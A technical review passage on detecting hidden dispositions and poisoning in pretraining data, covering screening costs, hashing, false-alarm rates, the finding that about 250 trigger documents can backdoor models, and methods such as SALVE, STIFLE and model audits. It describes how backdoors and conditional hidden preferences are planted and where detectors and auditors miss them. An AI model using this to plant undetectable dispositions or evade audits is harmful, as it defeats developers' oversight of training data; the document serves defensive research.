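To screen pretraining data, a developer has to run a method over trillions of tokens and then decide what to do with the documents it flags. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that documents in DCLM, a public collection of web text, average 1,243 tokens. At that length, 10 billion documents contain about 12 trillion tokens. Current training sets are similar in size or larger. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens.

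### One pass over the text

Counting function words takes little compute, because a program reads each document once and adds to a few hundred counters. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison et al., 2026) reports that a similar job, splitting text into words and processing short sequences of them, took about 0.15 seconds per million characters on one processor core. At that speed, 10 billion documents (about 60 trillion characters) would take 2,500 core-hours, or about a day and a half on one 64-core machine. The same pass could also count letter sequences and punctuation.

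Detectors based on probability need far more computation, because a language model has to process every token. For a model with N weights and a text of D tokens, this takes about 2ND operations, since each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes about 4ND more to work out how each weight should change, for a total of 6ND. Binoculars runs two models over the text, so it needs about 4ND operations, two-thirds of what it takes to train one of them on the same text. With 7 billion weights per model and 12.4 trillion tokens, Binoculars would need 3.5 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.2 × 10²³ for training.

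Scoring adds a smaller share of compute when a developer is training a much larger model. The model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Scoring all that text with two 7-billion-weight models would add about 8% to the training compute.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) measured detector speeds on web pages. Binoculars processed 10.6 texts per second, and an open version of Pangram with 3 billion parameters processed 30.1. The table extrapolates these speeds to 10 billion documents.

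| Method | Cost for 10 billion documents |
|---|---|
| Counting function words | 2,500 hours on one processor core |
| Open Pangram | 92,000 hours at the measured speed |
| Binoculars | 262,000 hours at the measured speed |
| Comparing every pair of documents | 1,600 years at a billion comparisons per second |

A thousand copies of Binoculars running in parallel would finish in 11 days. Large developers already do work of this kind. For example, NVIDIA used a language model to filter uninformative pages out of its translated web data, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens. So compute alone does not rule out methods that process each document once, although an LLM judge as large as the model in training would be hard to justify.

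### Comparing documents with each other

Some uses of stylometry compare documents with each other, for instance to group documents that share a style or to find several rewrites of one article. A collection of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 10 billion documents. No developer can check them all, so practical methods skip nearly all the pairs that have no chance of matching.

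Hashing is the simplest way to do this. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number, always giving the same number for the same text and almost always different numbers for different texts. To find exact copies, a program hashes every document once and looks for repeated numbers.

To find near-copies, the program then breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences. It measures the similarity of two documents as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. MinHash estimates this without comparing the full lists. It hashes every sequence in a document, keeps only the smallest result, and repeats this with other hash functions. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value under a given hash function equals their similarity, so the fraction of hash functions for which they match is an estimate of it.

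Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts these values into groups and compares two documents only if they agree on a whole group. If each document has 20 groups of five values, two documents with similarity s become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰.

The program has an over 99.9% chance of flagging a pair with a similarity of 0.8 and a 0.6% chance at a similarity of 0.2, so it finds most near-copies and skips most other pairs.

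Paraphrasing easily defeats this method. In the earlier made-up example, one teacher wrote "The software update significantly improved system performance" and the other wrote the same sentence with "dramatically" instead of "significantly". Each sentence contains four sequences of four words, and all four include the changed word, so the two sentences have a similarity of zero.

FindMyText, which Olsen and colleagues released in July 2026, finds shared passages by hashing every sequence of four words. It keeps the smallest of every six consecutive hashes, so a shared passage of at least nine words always produces at least one matching hash. An index records where each hash occurs. Two documents count as a match only if they share at least five hashes in the same order and with similar spacing. In a test on 50.7 million web documents, the program had an AUROC of 0.999 and took about 0.45 seconds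 per query on a 64-core machine.

Olsen and colleagues built it to find copied passages, for example of copyrighted books, and their test counts a document reworked by a language model as a non-match. A developer who already has a dataset known to carry a disposition could use it to check whether any of that dataset is in the corpus. Checking 50,000 long documents would take about six hours with an index of that size. But many of the answers in Phantom Transfer are too short to produce five matching hashes. Looking up all 10 billion documents would take about 140 years on one machine, even with an index 200 times too small.

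Nearest-neighbour search can find documents that share meaning or style rather than exact words. It links each document's embedding to some of its close neighbours, so a search can move from neighbour to neighbour towards the best match instead of checking the whole collection. Embeddings of 768 numbers for 10 billion documents would take about 15 terabytes, which is manageable, but producing them requires running a neural network over the whole corpus.

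An embedding search did very badly in the FindMyText test, with an AUROC of 0.000 on Wikipedia articles. It rated articles with shuffled and paraphrased passages as closer to the originals than documents that contained a real copied passage among other text. This suggests that such a search can link a rewrite to its source, but it would also link a neutral teacher's rewrite to the same source.

### What a sample can find

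A small sample is enough to answer questions about the corpus as a whole. Visokay and colleagues used snapshots of the public web that Common Crawl publishes regularly. Each snapshot has on average 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. By scoring about 72,000 pages from each, they could estimate the share of pages with machine-written or machine-edited text to within about one percentage point.

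They divided websites into six groups by their centrality in the network of links, sampled extra pages from the smallest groups, and corrected for this in the estimate. A developer could do the same with data suppliers. Testing 10,000 documents from each of 1,000 suppliers would cover only 0.1% of a 10-billion-document corpus, and it could reveal a supplier whose entire output differs from a suitable reference.

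A small random sample will probably miss rare documents. If 250 of the 10 billion documents carry a disposition, a random sample of 10 million has only a 22% chance of containing even one. Averaging scores over many documents doesn't help either. If the 250 documents' scores are shifted by 0.106 standard deviations, the figure from the previous section, a five-sigma result would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ documents, hundreds of millions of times as many as the corpus contains.

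### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a developer can afford to score every document and has a detector that catches 90% of the documents that carry a disposition and flags 1% of the others. No such detector exists. If 250 of 10 billion documents carried a disposition, it would flag 225 of them, along with about 100 million clean documents. Only one flag in about 444,000 would be correct. At one minute per document, checking the flagged documents would take one person about 800 years of full-time work.

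For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 44 million. To demonstrate a rate this low, a tester would have to run the detector on around 130 million clean documents with no false alarms.

False positive rates can be much higher on web pages than on a benchmark. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, then ran it on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no machine text. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, possibly because the detector was reacting to page templates.

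A better detector reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. On a random sample of 20,100 of these older pages, the open version flagged 1,593 and the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two. At that rate, Pangram 4 would still raise about a million false alarms in 10 billion documents. It also charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues did not use it on their full sample.

Another option is to flag a page only when two detectors agree. The open Pangram model and Binoculars made nearly independent mistakes on human text, and they both wrongly flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time. But each caught only about 72% of the machine-written English in a standard benchmark, and requiring both to agree would lower that to a little under 60%.

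However, a developer could delete the flagged documents without checking them. With the imaginary detector, this would remove 1% of the corpus and leave 25 bad documents, which might be too few to matter. Removing 1% of the corpus is a small loss, so a detector can be useful even when nearly all its flags are wrong.

Real tests on disposition-carrying text give very different results. Draganov and colleagues tried a basic word filter on Phantom Transfer, and it caught 4–5% of the bad documents and flagged 3.6% of the clean ones. At those rates, deleting every flagged document would remove 360 million clean documents and leave about 240 of the 250 bad ones.

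Deletion can also remove some people's writing more than others'. Liang tested seven detectors on text from the early ChatGPT period. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Newer detectors may be fairer, but an average false positive rate can hide this kind of difference.

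### How many documents an attack needs

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In some runs they added documents that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by hundreds of random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

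With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments. In some, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and in others, Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests.

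Clean documents rarely contain a trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. A hidden general preference, such as one for dolphins, has no trigger, so ordinary text can shift the model back towards its usual answers. This may be why the share of affected data mattered instead in Draganov and colleagues' small fine-tuning experiments.

Some dispositions may behave more like triggers. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, about 500 lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to make a model answer Michael in German. An attacker who ties a disposition to a name or topic might therefore need far fewer documents than one who wants it to appear everywhere.

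A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how many documents are bad. The table shows the results for the hypothetical detector, which catches 90% of bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

| Bad documents among 10 billion | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 225 | 100 million | 0.0002% |
| 10 million (0.1%) | 9 million | 100 million | 8% |
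| 1 billion (10%) | 900 million | 90 million | 91% |

If a model acquires a preference only when 10% of its training data carries it, the detector's accuracy on disposition-carrying text becomes a bigger problem than false alarms. At the basic word filter's detection and false-alarm rates, only about 12% of the flags in the last row would be correct, little better than picking documents at random.

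### Machine text is already everywhere

Treating all machine-written text as suspicious would flag many web pages, although AI-text detectors are much better at finding such text than at finding dispositions. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages with enough text contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was also higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on university and government sites (about 6%). The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

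In 10 billion pages from that snapshot, a perfect AI-text detector would flag 2.4 billion. If 250 of those carried a disposition, one flag in 9.6 million would be useful, which is worse than with the imaginary detector. Improving accuracy would not help, because every flagged page is already AI text. A developer who wants to avoid machine text could filter more cheaply by crawl date, since pages collected before 2022 contain very little of it, but a model trained only on those pages would know nothing about later events.

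Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains that there is far less human text than larger models need, and that rewriting lets a model learn more from the same source. A common method is to have a language model turn a web page into an encyclopedia article, a lesson, or a set of questions and answers.

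The amounts are large:

- For Trinity Large, a model by the company Arcee, a data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. The full data mix contained 20 trillion tokens.
- Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's public web dataset, includes rephrased pages. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA extended the rephrasing from the best pages to the next quality level in 110 snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.
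- In Nemotron 3 Ultra, filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first training phase and 38% of the second. NVIDIA does not give the synthetic share separately there.
- FinePhrase, which *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces, is a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.
- SYNTH, from *It's All Training* (2026), contains almost 80 billion tokens of entirely synthetic text based on 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

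Some developers now prefer rewritten text to real text of ordinary quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix that repeats the synthetic parts of Nemotron-CC several times and leaves out that dataset's large medium-quality sections. A detector for machine-written text would flag the documents that this developer chose to repeat.

In such a corpus, a developer rarely needs a detector to know which documents a model rewrote, because the dataset labels them. NVIDIA used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for all the rephrasing in the new version of its web dataset. At around 700 tokens per rewrite, 2.1 trillion tokens would be about 3 billion documents. There is no evidence that this model has a hidden disposition, but if a rephrasing model had one, it could affect a large share of the training data and reach every developer who downloads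 the dataset. Testing the rephrasing model directly would take much less work than searching billions of its rewrites for signs of a disposition.

### Does the effect occur in pretraining?

No published study seems to have shown that rewritten text can pass on a hidden disposition during pretraining. Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, but their documents contained an obvious trigger and gibberish. The studies of faithful paraphrases and of Phantom Transfer used fine-tuning on models that were already trained.

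*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the closest evidence. They ran the number-list experiment on small models that had only been pretrained, with teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal. Some models had different starting weights, and some were pretrained on the same data in a different order. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those cases.

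| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The rows with different starting weights are the most relevant to pretraining, because a new model normally starts from random weights, while the model that rewrites its data is already trained. In that case, the theorem by Cloud and colleagues gives no reason to expect transfer. The table suggests that transfer can still happen but is usually weak. Shared word associations may also matter less early in pretraining, before the new model has learned them.

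Other results in the study make pretraining look less safe. The preference transferred even when Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a Pythia model with plain gradient descent, so the effect in this model required neither LoRA nor Adam. This weakens the argument that pretraining is protected because it adjusts every weight. They also tested checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one, so some checkpoints passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly.

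In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. These lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models and 5–36% in four OLMo models. Where frequencies carry much of the signal, a simple count could in principle detect it, given a matched reference. But earlier studies of chat-tuned models found that similar changes removed most of the transfer, so the result may not apply to the models developers use for rewriting.

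In another experiment, the student wrote the training text itself and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for the next token at each position, so there was nothing in the text to detect. The preference still transferred after the researchers removed text with words related to the animal. NVIDIA used a form of this method, called on-policy distillation, after pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer who uses it would have to examine the teacher instead of the text.

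A direct test of rewritten text in pretraining would take relatively little computation. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* already pretrained models with 400 million to 2 billion weights on rephrased text. A researcher could give the rephrasing model a preference in one run and not in another. Two runs, each training a model with 400 million weights on 8 billion tokens, would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one nine-thousandth of the computation needed to score 10 billion documents with Binoculars. Even if models this small showed no effect, larger ones might, since Phantom Transfer affected more targets in larger students.

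## Detection that uses a language model's own probabilities and training updates

Stylometry describes a text by counting its words and letters, but whether the text carries a disposition depends on how a language model responds to it. Several research groups have therefore measured the probability that a language model assigns to a text under different instructions, how training on the text changes the model's weights, or how the model behaves after that training.

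### Working back to the teacher's prompt

In September 2026 Hu, Koyejo and Potts proved, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, that a prompted teacher's text contains enough information to identify the prompt. Suppose the teacher answers requests x under a system prompt s\*. Anyone with the same model can try a different prompt s and calculate the average loss on the teacher's responses y:

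L(s) = E[ −log p(y | x, s) ]

Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s\*) splits this into two parts:

L(s) = E[ H(p(· | x, s\*)) ] + E[ KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s)) ]

H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher's responses are even to someone who knows its prompt, and it doesn't depend on s. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from section 2, here between the teacher's predictions and those under s. It is never negative and is zero when s is the true prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower loss.

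Suppose a dolphin-loving teacher writes "dramatically" 60% of the time and "significantly" 40%, and its neutral copy does the reverse. The average loss for that word is 0.673 under the dolphin prompt, all of it entropy, and 0.754 under the neutral prompt. The extra 0.081 is the divergence.

The proof that only one prompt reaches the minimum relies on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, which implies that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same predictions. But the predictions can be nearly the same, so a limited dataset may not distinguish "You love dolphins" from "You adore dolphins", although recovering either prompt would be enough for detection. Real data also violate the proof's assumptions, because experimenters filter the responses and often prevent the teacher from choosing improbable tokens. If the teacher acquired its disposition through fine-tuning, there is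 no prompt to recover.

### How SALVE searches for the prompt

Nobody can try every possible prompt. Hu and colleagues approximate the search with a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization):

1. They replace the system prompt with a soft prompt, a series of 128 vectors that need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors until the model predicts the training text as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.
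2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often puts the vectors into fluent words, but sometimes falls back on a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. To get a better wording, they sample 64 possible first sentences, use each as the system prompt, and measure the loss on 256 training examples. They keep the best four, sample 16 continuations of each, and go on like this for 12 rounds. The result is the version with the lowest loss.

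The tests of SALVE used number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The table compares SALVE with some alternatives, and its last column shows how often the model named the animal as its favourite when given the prompt.

| System prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal | Favourite-animal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
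| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by LARGO (an earlier soft-prompt method) | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Found by GBDA (a gradient-based search over words) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| Found by OPRO (a language model proposes prompts) | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

SALVE recovered a prompt from the cat data about an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Several gradient-based searches also lowered the loss, but the prompts they found were gibberish. LARGO came close on the owl data in one run, with a prompt about "Bumblebee like birds".

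OPRO gave GPT-5.4-mini sample lists and the scores of earlier proposals. Its best proposal for the cat data was a "strict numeric puzzle solver". When the teacher was told to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO recovered that instruction in all five runs. It can evidently recover a visible pattern, so its failure with animals fits the earlier finding that language models can't detect these preferences by reading the data.

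SALVE's step-by-step search made little difference here. Sampling many complete prompts and keeping the best one also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, although the step-by-step search found more readable prompts on harder data.

### How strong the signal is

The losses in the table must be averages per token. If 0.410 were the loss for a whole list, the model would assign that exact list a probability of e⁻⁰·⁴¹, or 66%, which is far too high for a series of nearly random numbers.

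The teacher's prompt therefore lowers the loss by 0.106 per token compared with the default prompt. The match with the shift of 0.106 standard deviations in section 6 is a coincidence. Over a list of 40 tokens, the difference adds up to about 4.2. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the list is on average about 70 times as probable under the teacher's prompt. The classifier that counted surface features of number lists had an AUROC of 0.53. The two results come from different experiments, but they suggest that single lists contain much more evidence than that classifier could use.

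Not all of this evidence is about the animal. GBDA's prompts never named the animal but still closed 60% of the gap between the default prompt and the true prompt. Some contained related words such as "loving", so part of the improvement may come from a general change in tone that cat-loving and dog-loving teachers would share.

A developer who suspects a particular disposition can skip the search and score each document with and without a matching prompt. Logit-Linear Selection uses the same score to choose text. Nobody seems to have measured how well this score works as a document-level filter.

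### Diluted, steered and selected data

Hu and colleagues next replaced part of each dataset with random numbers or with lists from an unprompted teacher. SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it, so most of the mixtures it missed didn't give students the preference. Hu and colleagues didn't test conditional dispositions, such as the one that made a model reply in German only to Michael.

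SALVE also recovered the animal from lists written by Llama teachers, although Llama students trained on them in the usual way barely changed. Students acquired the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens or a few emojis to their system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. A detector may therefore be correct when it flags a dataset that seems harmless in a test run, because a different training setup could transfer the disposition.

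The method was much less reliable when the teacher had a learned steering vector instead of a prompt. It identified the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search tested a prompt that named the animal, but a different prompt fitted the data better. This is a serious weakness for detecting accidental transfer, where the teacher's fault usually comes from training and there may be no short prompt that describes it well.

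SALVE did better on deliberately selected text. The researchers used Logit-Linear Selection to choose, from 740,000 preference pairs, 25,000 that leaned towards flattery or towards misalignment. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models, using the preference-training loss. A language model used each recovered prompt to make five guesses about how the data would change a model, and an LLM judge compared the guesses with the truth. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts usually led to a correct guess, while prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

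Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to have a hidden effect. A real fine-tuning set also teaches a format, a tone and a task, and a single short prompt may describe only those and miss any hidden effect.

### Gradients and average activity

A simpler approach examines how the model responds internally to the text. Hadley and Gultepe calculated gradients, which show how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its loss on the number lists. For teachers with a steering vector, the average gradient tended to align with that teacher's vector rather than with the vectors for other animals. The pattern was clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama. When they added the average gradients to Gemma's activity, its preferences moved moderately towards the right animals, but doing the same in Llama had no coherent effect.

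Average activity did not reveal the animal for these teachers (section 5). For prompted teachers, neither gradients nor activity revealed it. Even Gemma's gradients did not identify the animal on their own, since the tokens most closely associated with them were unrelated to it. The researchers noticed the alignment only because they already had a vector for each animal, which they consider unrealistic for a developer looking for an unknown disposition.

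SALVE also uses gradients, but it follows them for 2,500 steps and then has the model describe the result. That may be why it works on text from prompted teachers, while a single average does not.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a student's behaviour without training it. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), runs each training example through the original model and records the internal activity at the last token. It averages these records into a vector h for each layer. Then, while the model answers a question such as "What is your favourite animal?", MDF changes its activity a to

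a + αh,

where α sets the strength. If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that training will have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of answers by Qwen3-14B that named each target.

| Target | Before training | After training | MDF's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
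| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The predicted change for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also reduced the New York answers, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general, which MDF doesn't simulate. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, used as a judge of the data, detected anything for any target.

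The choice of α is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result, which was the highest rate wherever they list the results for each value. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so a method that picks the highest rate can't predict a decrease and will tend to predict some increase even for clean data. The researchers ignored changes below a threshold, which varied between models and tasks.

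In a safety test, the model gave unsafe answers to 44.9% of attack prompts after training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety, up from 40.8% before training. MDF had predicted 52.1%. MDF also did not separate secure from insecure code. It predicted 45.1% for secure code, where the actual rate was 47.9%, and 44.9% for insecure code, where the actual rate was 45.4%.

MDF took about 7.5 minutes on one GPU for the panda data, while training a student took 42 minutes. For a small dataset, a developer might as well train the student and ask it the same questions, which measures the effect directly. The time saved matters more for large datasets, especially as four examples were enough to predict some increase for Reagan. But all the examples in that test came from affected data, and the researchers have not tested mixtures of affected and unaffected data.

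### The change that several datasets share

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The method is for cases where one teacher model has generated several datasets. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls might write number lists, summaries and code. If a separate student is trained on each dataset, each learns a different skill, but they all shift towards preferring owls by a similar amount. STIFLE looks for the part of the weight change that is the same across students.

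It fine-tunes the same base model separately on each of m datasets and records the changes in the weights, Δ₁ to Δₘ. It then calculates their mean Δ̄ and their scatter matrix,

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ,

which shows how much the changes vary in each direction. The estimate of the trait's direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ roughly divides the mean in each direction by the variance in that direction. In a made-up example with three datasets, the students move 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 units in the owl direction, and 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of some skill. The mean is 1 in the owl direction and 6 in the skill direction. But the variances are 0.005 and 10.7, so after division the owl direction has a weight of 200 and the skill direction about 0.56.

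Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the true direction under three assumptions:

- The trait moves every student the same way, and by a more consistent amount than any shared skill does.
- Datasets that teach more of a skill don't systematically transmit more of the trait.
- The changes specific to each task point in unrelated directions, so they nearly cancel in the average.

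A direction's inconsistency is its variance divided by the square of its mean. If the trait's inconsistency is at most ρ₁ and every shared skill's is at least ρ₂, then at most about (ρ₁/ρ₂)² of the estimate's squared length points away from the trait.

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and ten tasks. They estimated the direction û from nine students, then edited the tenth by subtracting α times its movement along û. For some α between 0 and 1, the animal preference returned to its original level and the student still performed its task well.

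Much larger values of α can reveal the trait. When α was between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions like "What is the capital of France?". It also gave the animal when asked for its least favourite, so this test may reveal the topic of a disposition without showing whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. At higher values of α, the student became incoherent.

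STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait. A harmless habit shared by all the text from one teacher, such as short answers, could also satisfy the same assumptions. Egan and colleagues therefore describe the method as a screening procedure and leave the interpretation to a person. They used one model and small LoRA adapters, and gave the teacher the same animal prompt for every task. A conditional disposition might affect some datasets more than others and violate the first assumption.

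### Auditing the trained model

A developer can also train a model on the data and then examine the model. Draganov and colleagues did this with Phantom Transfer students that favoured Reagan, and with others that favoured Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan. They asked each student four questions, including "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the answers. The table shows the percentage of evaluations in which GPT-5 flagged the student, and the percentage in which its explanation named the right target. For the conditional students, either Reagan or Catholicism counted as right.

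| Student | Always favours Reagan: flagged | Target named | Conditional: flagged | Target named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 100 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

These four questions revealed far more than any filter applied to the training text. However, the judge also flagged the clean model in 30% of evaluations and often couldn't identify the preference in the affected students. The only control was a Gemma model, so some of the difference between it and the other three students may come from the model family. Conditional preferences mostly went undetected, except in Gemma.

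Having the model complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Petri, an automated auditor, uses one language model to question the model being tested and another to score the conversation. It barely distinguished affected models from the clean one.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) found a way to make an audit more sensitive. They gave a Llama model a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta by training it to match a prompted teacher's probabilities, so there was no suspicious text to inspect. They stopped training at a point where the model expressed the preference only when asked about the subject, so an auditor who never asked about soft drinks would probably miss the preference for Fanta.

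Their method starts from a clean copy of the base model and adds a cartridge, a small set of trained values that acts like a soft prompt at every layer. They train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary requests to imitate the suspect model. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it learns mainly the most consistent one. If that difference is the hidden preference, the copy expresses it more openly than the suspect does. The table shows the percentage of 30 audit sessions that found the preference.

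| Auditor and preference | Suspect model | Copy with cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Petri, owls | 37 | 70 |
| Petri, Fanta | 33 | 100 |
| AuditBench Investigator, owls | 13 | 30 |
| AuditBench Investigator, Fanta | 17 | 67 |

The rise from 13% to 30% could be due to chance, but the other rises are too large for that. Talaei and colleagues report similar gains in a second model family and after further training. Larger LoRA add-ons also learned the Fanta preference, yet Petri never found it in more than 47% of sessions. Talaei and colleagues argue that an add-on with more capacity also copies the many small changes that help hide the preference. The cartridge may have had an advantage, since it resembles the prompt that created the preference. Petri was also told to look for preferences, though not which ones.

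### Access, cost and prior knowledge

| Method | Access | Cost in the published tests | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The text and the weights of a suitable model | 1.5 hours on an A100 GPU per run | None about the disposition |
| Average gradients | The same | One pass over a sample of the text | A vector for each possible disposition |
| MDF | The same | 7.5 minutes on an A100 | Questions about the right subject |
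| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher, and the base model's weights | Ten fine-tuning runs per animal | Which datasets share a teacher |
| Cartridge | The suspect model and its base model | Training on 5,000 requests, then 30 audit sessions | The general type of disposition |
| Direct questioning | The trained model's answers | Four questions and a judge | None, but a condition can hide the disposition |

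A suitable model for SALVE is usually the one the teacher came from. The exception so far is selected preference data, where unrelated models also worked.

The compute SALVE needs depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the corpus. Running it once on a sample from each of 1,000 data suppliers would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 262,000 to run Binoculars on 10 billion documents. Like other sampling methods, this could reveal a supplier whose whole output came from one prompted teacher, but it would probably miss rare bad documents.

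### Records of which model produced the data

Several of these methods require knowing which model wrote the text. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from (its provenance) with tests of the data and audits of the trained model. Nobody seems to have measured how much provenance records would reduce the risk.

A useful record would include the exact model version, the system prompt, the requests, the sampling settings and any filters. A developer could use it to generate matched clean text, choose the right model for SALVE, group datasets by teacher for STIFLE, or question the teacher directly.

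Keeping a record takes almost no computation, but it requires an honest supplier who knows the data's history. Running the stated model with the stated prompt and comparing its output with the delivered text could reveal a false record, although small differences would be hard to interpret. A supplier may also not know that the model has a fault, in which case even an accurate record gives no warning.

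If someone selected the documents, the record would have to state who wrote them, which collection they came from, and how the supplier chose them.
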